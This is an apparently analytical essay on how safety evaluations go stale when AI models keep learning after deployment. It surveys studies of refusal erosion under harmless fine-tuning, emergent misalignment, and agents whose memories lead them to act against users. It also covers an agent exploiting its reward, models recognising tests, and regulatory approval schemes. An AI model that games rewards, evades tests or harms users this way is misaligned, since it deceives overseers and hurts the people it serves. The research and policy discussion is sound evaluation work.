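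Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained three open models on three harmless tasks in succession: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They used all six possible orders. They measured how many of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection each model complied with.

| Model | Before training | After three tasks, average | Range over the six orders |
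|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% |

In all 18 sequences, the model complied with harmful requests more often at the end than at the start. For Llama, a report based on the original checkpoint would have understated compliance by a factor of three to nine. The relative error for Gemma is also large, although the updated model still refused most harmful requests.

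The order of the tasks mattered a great deal. Llama complied with 20% of the requests after one sequence and 52% after another, though both used the same datasets. Science questions raised its compliance to only 10% when they came first, but models that ended with them complied with 48% on average. An evaluator who knew what a model would learn, but not in what order, could not have predicted its final compliance with any precision. Compliance could also rise and then fall within a sequence. Mistral's reached 73% after two tasks in one sequence and dropped to 58% after the third, so a test halfway through can overstate or understate the final rate.

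Part of the loss was a drop in the models' general tendency to refuse. On harmless requests that look dangerous, Llama's refusal rate fell from 72% to an average of 12% after training, and Mistral's fell from 13% to 4%. Someone who measured only excessive caution would have concluded that the updates had improved both models.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable losses in safety for other models trained on four tasks in sequence. Averaged over the stages of training, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 36.7% of AdvBench's harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B with 44.2% and Qwen3 4B with 16.6%. In a separate measurement before any further training, Qwen2.5 7B had complied with 2.1% and Llama 3.1 8B with 3.2%.

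The losses depended heavily on which examples the models learned from. When Bach and colleagues left out the examples that required the largest changes to the weights and trained on a fifth of the data, average compliance fell to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%. A random fifth gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so the smaller amount of training explains only some of the improvement. The damaging examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, which conflicted with the models' tendency to answer at length. Their content was not suspicious, so a developer who screened users' data for harmful material would have let them through.

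Developers can also mix examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 such examples to the 5,000 for each task and also penalised departures from the original model's outputs. By the end of training, Llama complied with 1.1% of harmful requests and Mistral with 7.4%, both lower than at the start. But Mistral now refused 61.5% of the harmless requests that look dangerous, up from 13.0%. It had become so much more cautious that the original checkpoint's test results no longer described it.

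### How often updates reduce safety

Controlled experiments that train a few models can establish that harmless data causes the problem, but they provide less evidence about how common it is among the models people build in practice. Medical models allow a rough check because many developers have fine-tuned general models for medicine and published the results.

According to *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), medical training raised the rate of unsafe responses by 59.6 percentage points in one version of the UltraMedical model. In another model, Aloe-Beta, the rate fell from 59.7% to 23.9%. Aloe-Beta's developers had included medical safety examples in its training, which is the most likely reason for the improvement.

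*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models had fewer violations, and the overall difference was not significant. This qualifies the controlled experiments, in which safety always declined. But in this study UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts and Aloe models were less safe, which is the opposite of the other result.

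The two studies used different requests, and the choice of baseline may also matter. Aloe-Beta had plenty of room to improve because its base model gave unsafe responses most of the time. Even so, the conflict makes it hard to treat safety as a single property that survives an update or doesn't, since one finding about a model's safety may hold while another does not. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for detecting and repairing lost safety, relies on several benchmarks because a single one is an unreliable summary.

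The kind of training matters as well as the data. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models kept their safeguards on five benchmarks after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers, such as solutions to maths problems. Composer's rewards depend instead on users' reactions, which could teach it to refuse less, so the result may not apply to it.

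### Emergent misalignment

The studies so far measure whether a model still refuses requests that it refused before. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Retesting only the behaviour that an update was meant to change could therefore miss serious changes elsewhere.

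The first reports made the effect look more common than it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing which ones got interesting answers. On those questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger test with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how the speaker would treat someone who had betrayed them. Another model scored the completions. For each model tested, they compared a version trained on insecure code with a version trained on secure code, to separate emergent misalignment from the general effects of fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment appeared again in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two showed it in both training runs, and another three in one.

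Both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion weights, and susceptibility rose with size across the sample. The experiments on lost refusals mostly used models with fewer than ten billion weights, which are easier to train and study, so their results may understate how much narrow training harms larger models.

The timing of the effect is more encouraging. Training lasted 40 steps, and in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 with no detectable misalignment. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. But a system that keeps learning is designed not to stop, so its developer would need to test checkpoints often enough to notice when further training on the same kind of material had begun to do harm.

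Even these rates are provisional. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models towards bad behaviour and back again, and reproduced emergent misalignment. Both the misalignment and the recovery were highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. The rapid recovery reported in earlier studies largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

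Insecure code is also an unusual kind of training data that a careful developer would try to exclude. A system that learns in deployment could acquire similar data by exploiting its reward, as Composer did with its broken tool calls. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which training on reward hacking led to broader misalignment even without harmful content. It is not yet known whether this can happen in a commercial product that learns from its users.

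### Agents that learn from their own experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied systems that are closer to continual learning, because the agent generates its own experience and no developer selects each example. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful results that nobody intended. Unlike the researchers who ran the experiments on emergent misalignment, they did not deliberately train models on bad examples.

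In one experiment, a model called Absolute-Zero invented coding tasks for itself and learned by solving them. The researchers tested it on HarmBench every ten training steps, and its safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Extra safety training raised one version's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's level before it trained on its own tasks. Programs can check solutions to coding tasks, so this result is also evidence that checkable rewards do not always protect safety. Another agent, which operated a computer, avoided phishing websites before it trained itself but not afterwards.

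An agent can start refusing fewer harmful requests without any change to its weights. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then worked through programming problems for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. With those summaries in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, refusals recovered only to 66.9%.

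Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on a web agent whose weights were also fixed. The agent became more inclined to act unsafely when it had memories of carrying out harmless tasks. Memories of refusing made it safer but led it to refuse legitimate requests.

These results complicate the argument's contrast between frozen and updating models, because a test result can stop applying when only the stored memory changes. Evaluators therefore have to check what the system has stored as well as whether its weights are the same. Still, Barez is right that changes to a store are easier to undo. In a separate set of 40 cases about sales, finance, medicine and customer service, Shao and colleagues found that memories of past successes often led models to act against the interests of users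 or companies. Without memories, the same models did nothing unsafe in these cases.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, researchers tested an agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This shows that one event can end a stable record, but a single simulation with few test requests can't show how often that happens.

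### Which findings expire first

A more defensible reading of premise 3 is that findings expire at different rates, and that evaluators usually cannot tell from the checkpoint alone how long each will last. The ordinary version of Llama 3.2 shows that the stronger reading, in which every finding becomes worthless at the first update, is false. Refusal rates are among the least durable findings. They changed severalfold after a few harmless tasks, and the size of the change depended on the order of training.

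Findings about what a model can do seem to last longer. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, scores on earlier tasks fell by only about two points on average as the models learned new ones. Bach and colleagues found that the choice of training method greatly affected safety but barely changed scores on general tests of reading and common sense. However, medical training reduced Qwen3's score on maths problems by 32.5 points, so recently acquired skills can disappear quickly.

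A finding that a model lacks an ability may not hold after an update, because the purpose of learning is to add abilities. Mistral originally scored 9.8 on the code-completion task and about 54 after training on it. Safety reports often depend on such findings, for example that a model cannot give much help with a cyberattack. Updates may therefore make capability tests unreliable about the weaknesses that a safety judgement depends on, even if the tests remain accurate about the model's strengths.

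Work on the geometry of neural networks offers one explanation for why refusals are so fragile. Bach and colleagues draw on work by Peng and colleagues, who made small random changes to models' weights. As the changes grew, capabilities declined gradually, while safety barely changed until it collapsed at a boundary. A model inside that boundary would pass a safety test however close it was to leaving it.

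*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning disrupted the later stages of processing that turn a model's internal representation of what is unsafe into a refusal. Fine-tuning did not destroy the representation itself, so a model could still represent a request as dangerous and answer it anyway.

Barez hopes that evaluators could check whether the mechanisms behind refusal survive an update, but finding the representation of refusal intact would not be enough. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that strongly influences whether many models refuse. In the version of Mistral trained with safety reminders, this direction had a similarity of 0.96 to the original, where 1 means no change. Yet that version gave far fewer harmful answers and far more unnecessary refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual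 Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that small shifts in a similar measure accompanied refusals in some models, while two Llama models showed the opposite trend. Better measures may exist, but a small internal change does not guarantee that an earlier test result still holds.

How fast the damage accumulates is also uncertain. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that tests soon after the first updates can be falsely reassuring. In their theory, safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions among the billions in which weights can move. Harmless training does not push the weights along these directions at first, but the curvature of the training problem gradually bends their path towards them. Under stated conditions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t. The damage grows with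 the square of that distance, so early in training it increases at least in proportion to

λγ²t⁴,

where λ is how sharply safety falls in the sensitive directions and γ is how strongly the path bends. If damage follows this curve, doubling the amount of training multiplies it by 16. A loss of 0.1 units after ten steps would become 1.6 after twenty and 25.6 after forty.

The law describes an idealised model near the start of training on one task, and it is stated in terms of the probability the model gives to ideal answers, not the share of harmful requests it accepts. Absolute-Zero's gradual decline and Mistral's partial recovery show that real systems need not follow such a curve. But a cautious developer could easily see almost no change over the first few updates and assume that the next few will be equally harmless, which the theory identifies as a mistake.

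None of the experiments lasted long by the standards of a deployed product. The fine-tuning sequences had three or four tasks, Absolute-Zero trained for 200 steps, and the customer-service agent ran for 100 rounds. In their review of the literature on self-improving systems, Pu and colleagues name the lack of longer observation as one of its main gaps. If Cursor kept to a five-hour cycle, it would release about 1,750 checkpoints a year. Each of those updates may be smaller than a round of fine-tuning, and Cursor tests the checkpoints before release, so the published rates of decline cannot simply be multiplied by that number.

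## Evaluations for systems that keep changing

According to Premise 4, nothing anyone does before deployment can make up for findings that go out of date. A single useful precaution would refute this claim. It is harder to judge whether the available precautions are sufficient, which depends partly on what developers can still test at each update and after release.

### Testing the update rule

Laforsch and Tollrian measured a reaction norm by raising members of one clone in different beakers and comparing their helmets. An evaluator can study an update rule similarly, by copying the release checkpoint and giving each copy a different simulated history. The evaluator applies the update rule after every batch of experience and tests the resulting models. Some histories would be ordinary, while in others hostile simulated users might punish every refusal, reward harmful answers or coordinate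 their feedback. The evaluator can then estimate how often the update rule turns an acceptable model into an unacceptable one.

A model's experience D_t depends partly on its current weights θ_t, because users react to the model's behaviour, whereas the chemicals in the flea's beaker are the same whatever the flea does. When Composer began to ask more questions, for example, it also began to receive different feedback. An evaluator therefore needs simulated users who respond to each new version of the model, and can't just replay a recording of past interactions.

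Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, ran a simpler test, with recorded data, on software that plans a car's path. They trained two planners on seven groups of driving scenes, one group after another, and scored them in simulated traffic. Diffusion Planner, one of the two, started at 0.823. After updates through a small adapter, it ended at 0.318 and 0.364 in two runs with the same order of groups, but at 0.776 when the researchers reversed the order. When each update also included examples from earlier groups, the final scores in the corresponding runs were between 0.786 and 0.828. Developers can therefore use this kind of test to find out, before release, whether one update rule is much safer than another.

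An evaluation can also mislead if it stops too soon. In the run that ended at 0.318, the planner averaged 0.79 over the first six checkpoints, and its score collapsed with the seventh group. The choice of histories also matters, because seven groups can be ordered in 5,040 ways and the researchers tried three.

Another problem is that a system may do well only on material it has already met. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes freezing what an agent has stored after 30 of 40 database tasks and testing it only on the last ten. The structure of the database changes after the twentieth task, so the agent has to cope with a change before the test begins. The paper also compares the full store with a version missing one entry, and repeats each comparison five times. This can show which entry caused harm, though removing a lesson from a model's weights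 would be much harder.

Even a good simulation misses rare histories. If 300 randomly chosen histories all end well, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such histories end badly. At one update every five hours, half a year contains 876 updates, so simulating 300 histories of that length would take 262,800 updates, as many as the real product would make in 150 years. Evaluators would have to use shorter histories or updates that need less computation, and the seventh group in the driving test shows what they might overlook by doing so.

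The confidence limit also applies only to the kinds of history that the simulator can produce. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more generally that testing before deployment can find certain kinds of failure but can't fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical surroundings. Hostile histories can reveal more weaknesses, but evaluators choose them for their difficulty, so the share that end badly doesn't estimate the failure rate among ordinary users. Attackers can also study the finished product and invent attacks the evaluators didn't think of.

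A system could still fail in many ways after release, but premise 4 requires more than that possibility. A test that exposes a collapse after seven updates gives the developer information that testing the original checkpoint would not have provided.

### Restricting where the weights can go

Instead of sampling histories, a developer can try to restrict what any history could do. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call a training method safe if, for every dataset D′,

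E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here M(θ, D′) is the change that the method makes to the weights θ. The function φ measures how badly the updated model handles an input x whose correct answer is y. For example, φ could be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The threshold δ is the highest acceptable average of φ. The condition covers every dataset, including hostile ones.

The researchers satisfy it by finding a region around the original weights in which every setting meets the requirement. If an update would take the weights outside the region, they move the weights back to the nearest permitted point. For example, the tiny network described earlier outputs w2 · w1 · x, with both weights equal to 1. If its output for an input of 1 must stay between 0.8 and 1.25, both weights can safely range from 0.9 to 1.1, because the output then stays between 0.81 and 1.21. An update that would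 otherwise raise w1 to 1.5 would raise it only to 1.1.

For a real network, the method gives each weight an interval and passes these intervals through the layers to find the worst output that any combination could produce. It widens the intervals as far as the requirement allows. Checking a region takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary pass through the network. With several requirements, the weights have to stay where all the regions overlap, which leaves less room to learn.

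The requirement concerns an average over all inputs of a certain kind, but the evaluator has only a sample. For a score between 0 and 1, a sample of N inputs calls for a safety margin of

√(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where β is the accepted probability of being wrong. With 1,000 inputs and β = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 20%, the evaluator would have to show that no setting in the region makes more than 16.1% errors on the sample.

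Developers can get such a guarantee before deployment, and it holds for any number of updates, so premise 4 is false for the properties they can certify this way. So far, they can certify few of the properties people care about. The guarantee covers one stated property on one distribution of inputs, so a model certified to refuse the harmful requests known at release might still comply with a new kind. The bounds also become looser in deep and wide networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all of a small image network, but for larger models they certified only a final layer on top of frozen weights.

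The restriction can also prevent useful learning. In one of the harder tests with handwritten digits, a network confined to a certified region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers had some data from that task in advance, they could allow a wider range for the weights that mattered to it, and accuracy rose to 73%. A developer who wants continual learning because users' needs are unpredictable will rarely have such data.

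### Keeping the released file

*In-Cell Learning* also confines each weight to an interval, but here the storage format determines the interval. A 4-bit file stores a weight as one of 16 codes together with a scale that it shares with neighbouring weights, so many exact values round to the same code. The method described in *In-Cell Learning* changes a weight only within the range that rounds to its original code:

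w = ŵ + M · tanh(u),

where ŵ is the released weight, M is how far it may move and u is the quantity that training adjusts. Since tanh(u) always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its range.

The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the release exactly. In two runs with an eight-billion-weight model, all 6.9 billion constrained weights still rounded to their original codes after each of six updates. The paper does not "claim that the release's validation transfers to the updated model", because users get the adjusted weights, which compute a different function.

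Their measurements support this caution. In the eight-billion-weight model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 13.7 points over the six updates, with 8.2 of those points lost after the first. In another experiment, the researchers forced every weight back into its range after training had already gone badly wrong. The resulting model had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 2.1 million, whereas working versions scored below 30. Barez's proposal to keep a model within some distance of its tested state therefore depends on the choice of distance. A certified region is safe for a stated property because someone has checked the outputs throughout it, and nobody has done that for the ranges that come from rounding.

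Each in-cell update also uses up some of the available range, so the operator eventually has to round the weights again and issue a new file. In the experiments, rounding again changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes. Developers can at least tell from the file when they have issued a new release, whereas ordinary weight updates produce a new file every time.

### Comparing one version with another

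At each update the developer has two versions to compare. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest measuring drift as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, a new version declines 20 that the old one answered and answers 20 that the old one declined. The overall refusal rate has not changed, but D is 4%, and the developer knows which 40 requests to inspect.

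The statistic D does not detect a change from a correct answer to a dangerous one, because both count as answers. It also does not distinguish improvements from deteriorations, and it reflects only the requests in the test set. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness separately and using two sets of requests, a permanent one for comparing versions and a fresh one that represents changed conditions. Even if D is zero, the two versions may respond differently to the next update.

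Small values of D can also add up to a large total change. If D is 0.1% at each of 876 updates, the last version may agree with the first on every request, or it may differ on as many as 87.6% of them. Evaluators can find the total change only by comparing the last version with the first.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after retraining. Thomson Reuters retrained an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, for legal, tax and journalistic work by updating all its weights. The original and retrained models were then given identical prompts under the same conditions. This retraining took place before release, but the same method would work for a system that learns in use.

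| Score (%) | Starting model | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Safety and values, average | 71.4 | 83.6 |
| – Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| – Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| – Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 93.4 |

A large improvement in political neutrality raised the average for safety and values by 12 points, even though the other two components fell. A rule based only on the average would have approved the update, and the loss of robustness would have gone unnoticed. The measured change in robustness also depends on which model is used for comparison. The team also made Snowdon, a version of the same starting model with different values, which scored 42.2 for robustness. Thomson is 18 points more robust than Snowdon but 6 points less robust than the starting model.

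Averages also hide losses in individual cases. In the driving study, the planner PlanTF initially passed 32 of 56 test scenarios. After updates that included earlier examples, its average score fell slightly, by less than the margin of error. However, it failed nine scenarios it had previously passed and passed five it had previously failed. An operator might well want to know about those nine before deploying the new version.

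Li and colleagues found that a convenient test can show improvement in a planner that has become worse at driving. In all 12 PlanTF runs, the updated planner drove worse than the original in simulation, where its earlier moves affected what happened next. Yet in half of those runs, it predicted the paths of recorded human drivers more accurately than the original. The researchers also kept one group of scenes out of the updates to see whether learning about other scenes had made the planner worse on that group.

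Repeating the same test at every checkpoint shows that something has changed, but not necessarily why. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) followed an agent that converts databases from one system to another. Its agreement with reference solutions rose from 0.141 to 0.155 after seven batches of experience. The improvement first became statistically clear at the fifth checkpoint, when the agent also switched strategies, so the gain is hard to attribute to steadily accumulating knowledge.

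After release, a model's environment may change while the model itself is changing. Behdin and colleagues point to the transport company Lyft, which alternates between two policies in live operation to measure the difference each one makes. Alternating between an old checkpoint and a new one would similarly separate the effect of an update from the effect of a change in the environment, such as a busy week.

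### How small risks add up

Cursor tests each checkpoint before releasing it, and a good gate of this kind stops most harmful updates. Over many updates, though, even a very good gate may let one through. If each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a harmful change that passes the gate, and these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such change in 876 updates is

1 − 0.999^876 = 58%.

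A 0.1% chance per update could arise if 1% of updates were harmful and the gate missed one in ten of them. Keeping the half-year risk to 5% would require a chance per update of about 0.006%, or one in 17,000.

Failures may not be independent, because one flaw in the tests could let through several related changes. Failures would then be more likely to come in groups, so the probability of at least one would be lower than 58%, although the expected number would still be 0.88. A stricter gate would reduce the expected number of failures but reject more good updates. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of harmless updates would block about 44 of them in half a year.

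These figures are for a harmful change that happens as a single event. Performance can also decline through a series of losses, each small enough to be acceptable. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Some drug trials require only that a new treatment be no more than slightly worse than the existing one. If each new treatment then becomes the standard for the next, the small losses can add up to a substantial one.

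Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated successive updates to diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version could be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that declined alternated from version to version. Each update followed the rules, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower.

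When the policy compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine changes on average. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. Comparing each proposal with the original, the obvious remedy, did badly in a second simulation, where the proposals first improved and then alternately worsened and improved.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly worsen | Final sensitivity, proposals improve, then vary |
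|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Software that is compared only with its original version can lose everything it has gained since release and still pass. Comparing it with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

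Each test in that policy also has some probability of approving a bad update, and the policy limits the sum of these probabilities to 0.2 over any 15 consecutive steps. Fifteen steps take more than a year for a medical device that changes once a month, but they would take about three days at Composer's pace. The same limit would then allow up to 12 bad approvals in half a year. To keep the sum within 0.2 for the whole half-year, the average test could have an error probability of only 0.023%, which would require far more data per test. Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

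Their guarantees also depend on fairly stable conditions. In a third simulation, the ranking of old and new versions changed over time, so a version could do better during the test but worse later. The policy that compared new versions with every approved version ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while software that never changed ended at 0.773. This limitation is serious because changing conditions are the main reason to want a system that keeps learning. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval policies that control errors when the data shift.

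### When every copy is different

If each user has a separate adapter that learns only from that user, there may be thousands of current versions to test instead of one. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, an article on medical AI, distinguishes variation over time from variation between copies at one time. According to the article, ethical discussion has mostly been about variation over time.

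Nobody can test every copy thoroughly, but evaluators can test a random sample. If n copies show no failures, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty copies is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, this limit is 1.0%. If a product has 100,000 copies, nearly 1,000 could still be faulty. To lower the limit to 0.01%, or ten copies, evaluators would have to test about 30,000 copies without finding a failure.

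The calculation assumes that a test always detects a faulty copy. If it detects only half of them, the limit after 300 clean results is about 2%. Failures may also be concentrated among certain users. If 1% of copies are in hospitals, a random sample of 300 will contain about three hospital copies, so evaluators should sample important groups separately. Because the copies keep learning after the test, the result gradually goes out of date.

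Shared weights are easier to evaluate because one set of tests covers every user, but any fault the tests miss also reaches every user. If users have separate copies, testing a sample of the copies may miss a fault that affects only a few people.

### Systems that learn from their tests

Testing more often reduces the time a fault goes unnoticed, but Barez's warning about models that learn to recognise tests applies here. Evaluators can easily remove part of this danger by testing a copy of the current weights and then deleting the copy, so that the test conversations never enter the training data.

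The test results can still influence the system. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate updates, all of which would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests them on the same 400 questions. By luck alone, the best candidate will typically score about 84%. If the developer releases it and repeats the process with the same questions, the product will increasingly fit those questions without necessarily improving at anything else. Choosing among versions by their scores is enough to cause this, even if nobody trains on the test.

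The approval policies that Feng and colleagues designed to control errors use only data collected after the developer has proposed a version, so the developer cannot have fitted the version to the test. However, a lower score on fresh questions may mean only that they are harder than the old ones. The best solution is to give the fresh questions to the old version as well, which requires the developer to keep earlier checkpoints, including the one that evaluators tested before release.

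### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. NIST said the proof supports a move away from "one and done" security, and it might seem to support premise 4 as well.

The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. The proof uses the statement that every program that outputs a forbidden prompt x is longer than n bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts.

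Now suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some x. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it finds one the checker accepts, and output that x. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, the program needs to contain only the number n, which takes about 20 bits if n is one million. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits yet outputs x, which contradicts the statement. So no checker can verify the statement, even where it is true.

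This argument shows that a checker cannot prove certain facts about the complexity of prompts, but it does not directly show that every filter will let some harmful prompt through. An impractical filter that rejected all prompts would stop the harmful ones without proving anything about programs. Showing that every useful filter has gaps requires a further argument about how filters handle ambiguous language. For that, Vassilev relies on known attacks, such as harmful requests in the form of poetry, role-play or pictures made of letters. These attacks are good evidence for the practical conclusion, but they are not part of the proof.

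Even if we accept the conclusion in full, it offers little support for premise 4. It concerns prompts and guardrails, not changes to weights, and applies to a frozen model as much as to one that keeps learning. It also covers only the existence of a successful attack, not how common such attacks are or how hard they are to find, both of which testing before release can help estimate.

NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails frequently and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. If a developer follows this advice, the system will keep changing even if the model's weights stay frozen. Each new set of guardrails may block requests that the old set allowed or allow requests that it blocked, so the developer needs to compare it with earlier versions too.

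## Rules for products that learn after approval

Regulators usually approve one version of a product, and a maker that changes it significantly has to apply again. A company selling software that learns in use would have to apply continually or stop the software from learning. US medical device rules and the EU AI Act both let the maker describe future changes in advance, so that the original assessment covers them too. In effect, the assessment covers part of the update rule as well as the first checkpoint.

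### The debate over locked algorithms

A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, while an adaptive one may give a different output as it learns. By 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised several medical devices that used machine learning, typically with locked algorithms. In April of that year it published a discussion paper on how to handle changes to such software. FDA (2024) traces the present system of change plans to that paper.

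In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) described the "update problem" facing regulators of medical software that keeps learning. If a regulator authorises only the version it has examined, patients lose the benefit of later learning, but if it lets the software adapt, its findings may no longer apply. The researchers argued that regulators should worry less about whether an algorithm is locked and more about whether the whole system stays reliable on new data and treats similar patients alike. Locking removes only one source of error, because a locked algorithm can still fail when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat a different population.

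This is a good argument for monitoring every device, locked or not, but a weaker one against reviewing changes in advance, because monitoring detects a bad update only after the device has used it on patients.

### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which a maker submits with its application to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts:

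1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their impact, including benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, changes must stay within the device's intended use, and a change that is outside the plan or fails the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission.

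Suppose a program detects 95% of cases of bleeding in brain scans. Its plan lets the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that each new version detects at least 90% of cases in a separate test set. The maker could release a version that scores 92%, but not one that scores 88%. It could not use the plan to make the program diagnose tumours, however well the new version did.

The FDA does not accept open-ended plans. It recommends a "limited number" of modifications, each specific enough for the maker to verify, according to Baumhardt (2025) in *Small Change*. The division reviewing a device decides which changes are suitable, according to FDA slides on the guidance. These limits make the plan easier to assess, but they exclude much of what makes continual learning attractive, because a maker that can list its modifications in advance already knows roughly what the device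 will need to learn.

The guidance covers both updates that the maker releases by hand and, as the National Law Review notes, changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. Healthcare Dive reports that makers should specify which kind they intend, and whether all devices will change in the same way or differently for particular hospitals or patients. A company may therefore propose a device that retrains itself separately in each hospital, though this does not mean that the FDA has authorised one. Writing a protocol that adequately tests every hospital's copy would be hard.

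Whether a plan would catch gradual change depends on its acceptance criteria. In the example, the program could lose one percentage point in each of five updates and still pass, but the 90% floor would stop any further decline. A protocol that compared each version only with the one before it would allow bio-creep. A device that adapts continuously has no release date on which to run the test, so its protocol would have to set a timetable for testing as well as a floor.

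Another FDA rule occasionally provides a fixed point of comparison. Many makers use a route called 510(k), in which they show that a new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. RAPS (2024), the news service of a professional body for regulatory staff, quotes the guidance as requiring a comparison with the predicate as it was before any changes under its plan. Losses that built up under the plan therefore cannot lower the standard for the next device. However, if the FDA later clears a device that includes those changes, that device can become a predicate too, so the standard can still shift from one clearance to the next. A product that changes only within its plan never triggers this comparison.

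### Learning within assessed limits in the EU

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software for tasks such as ranking job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

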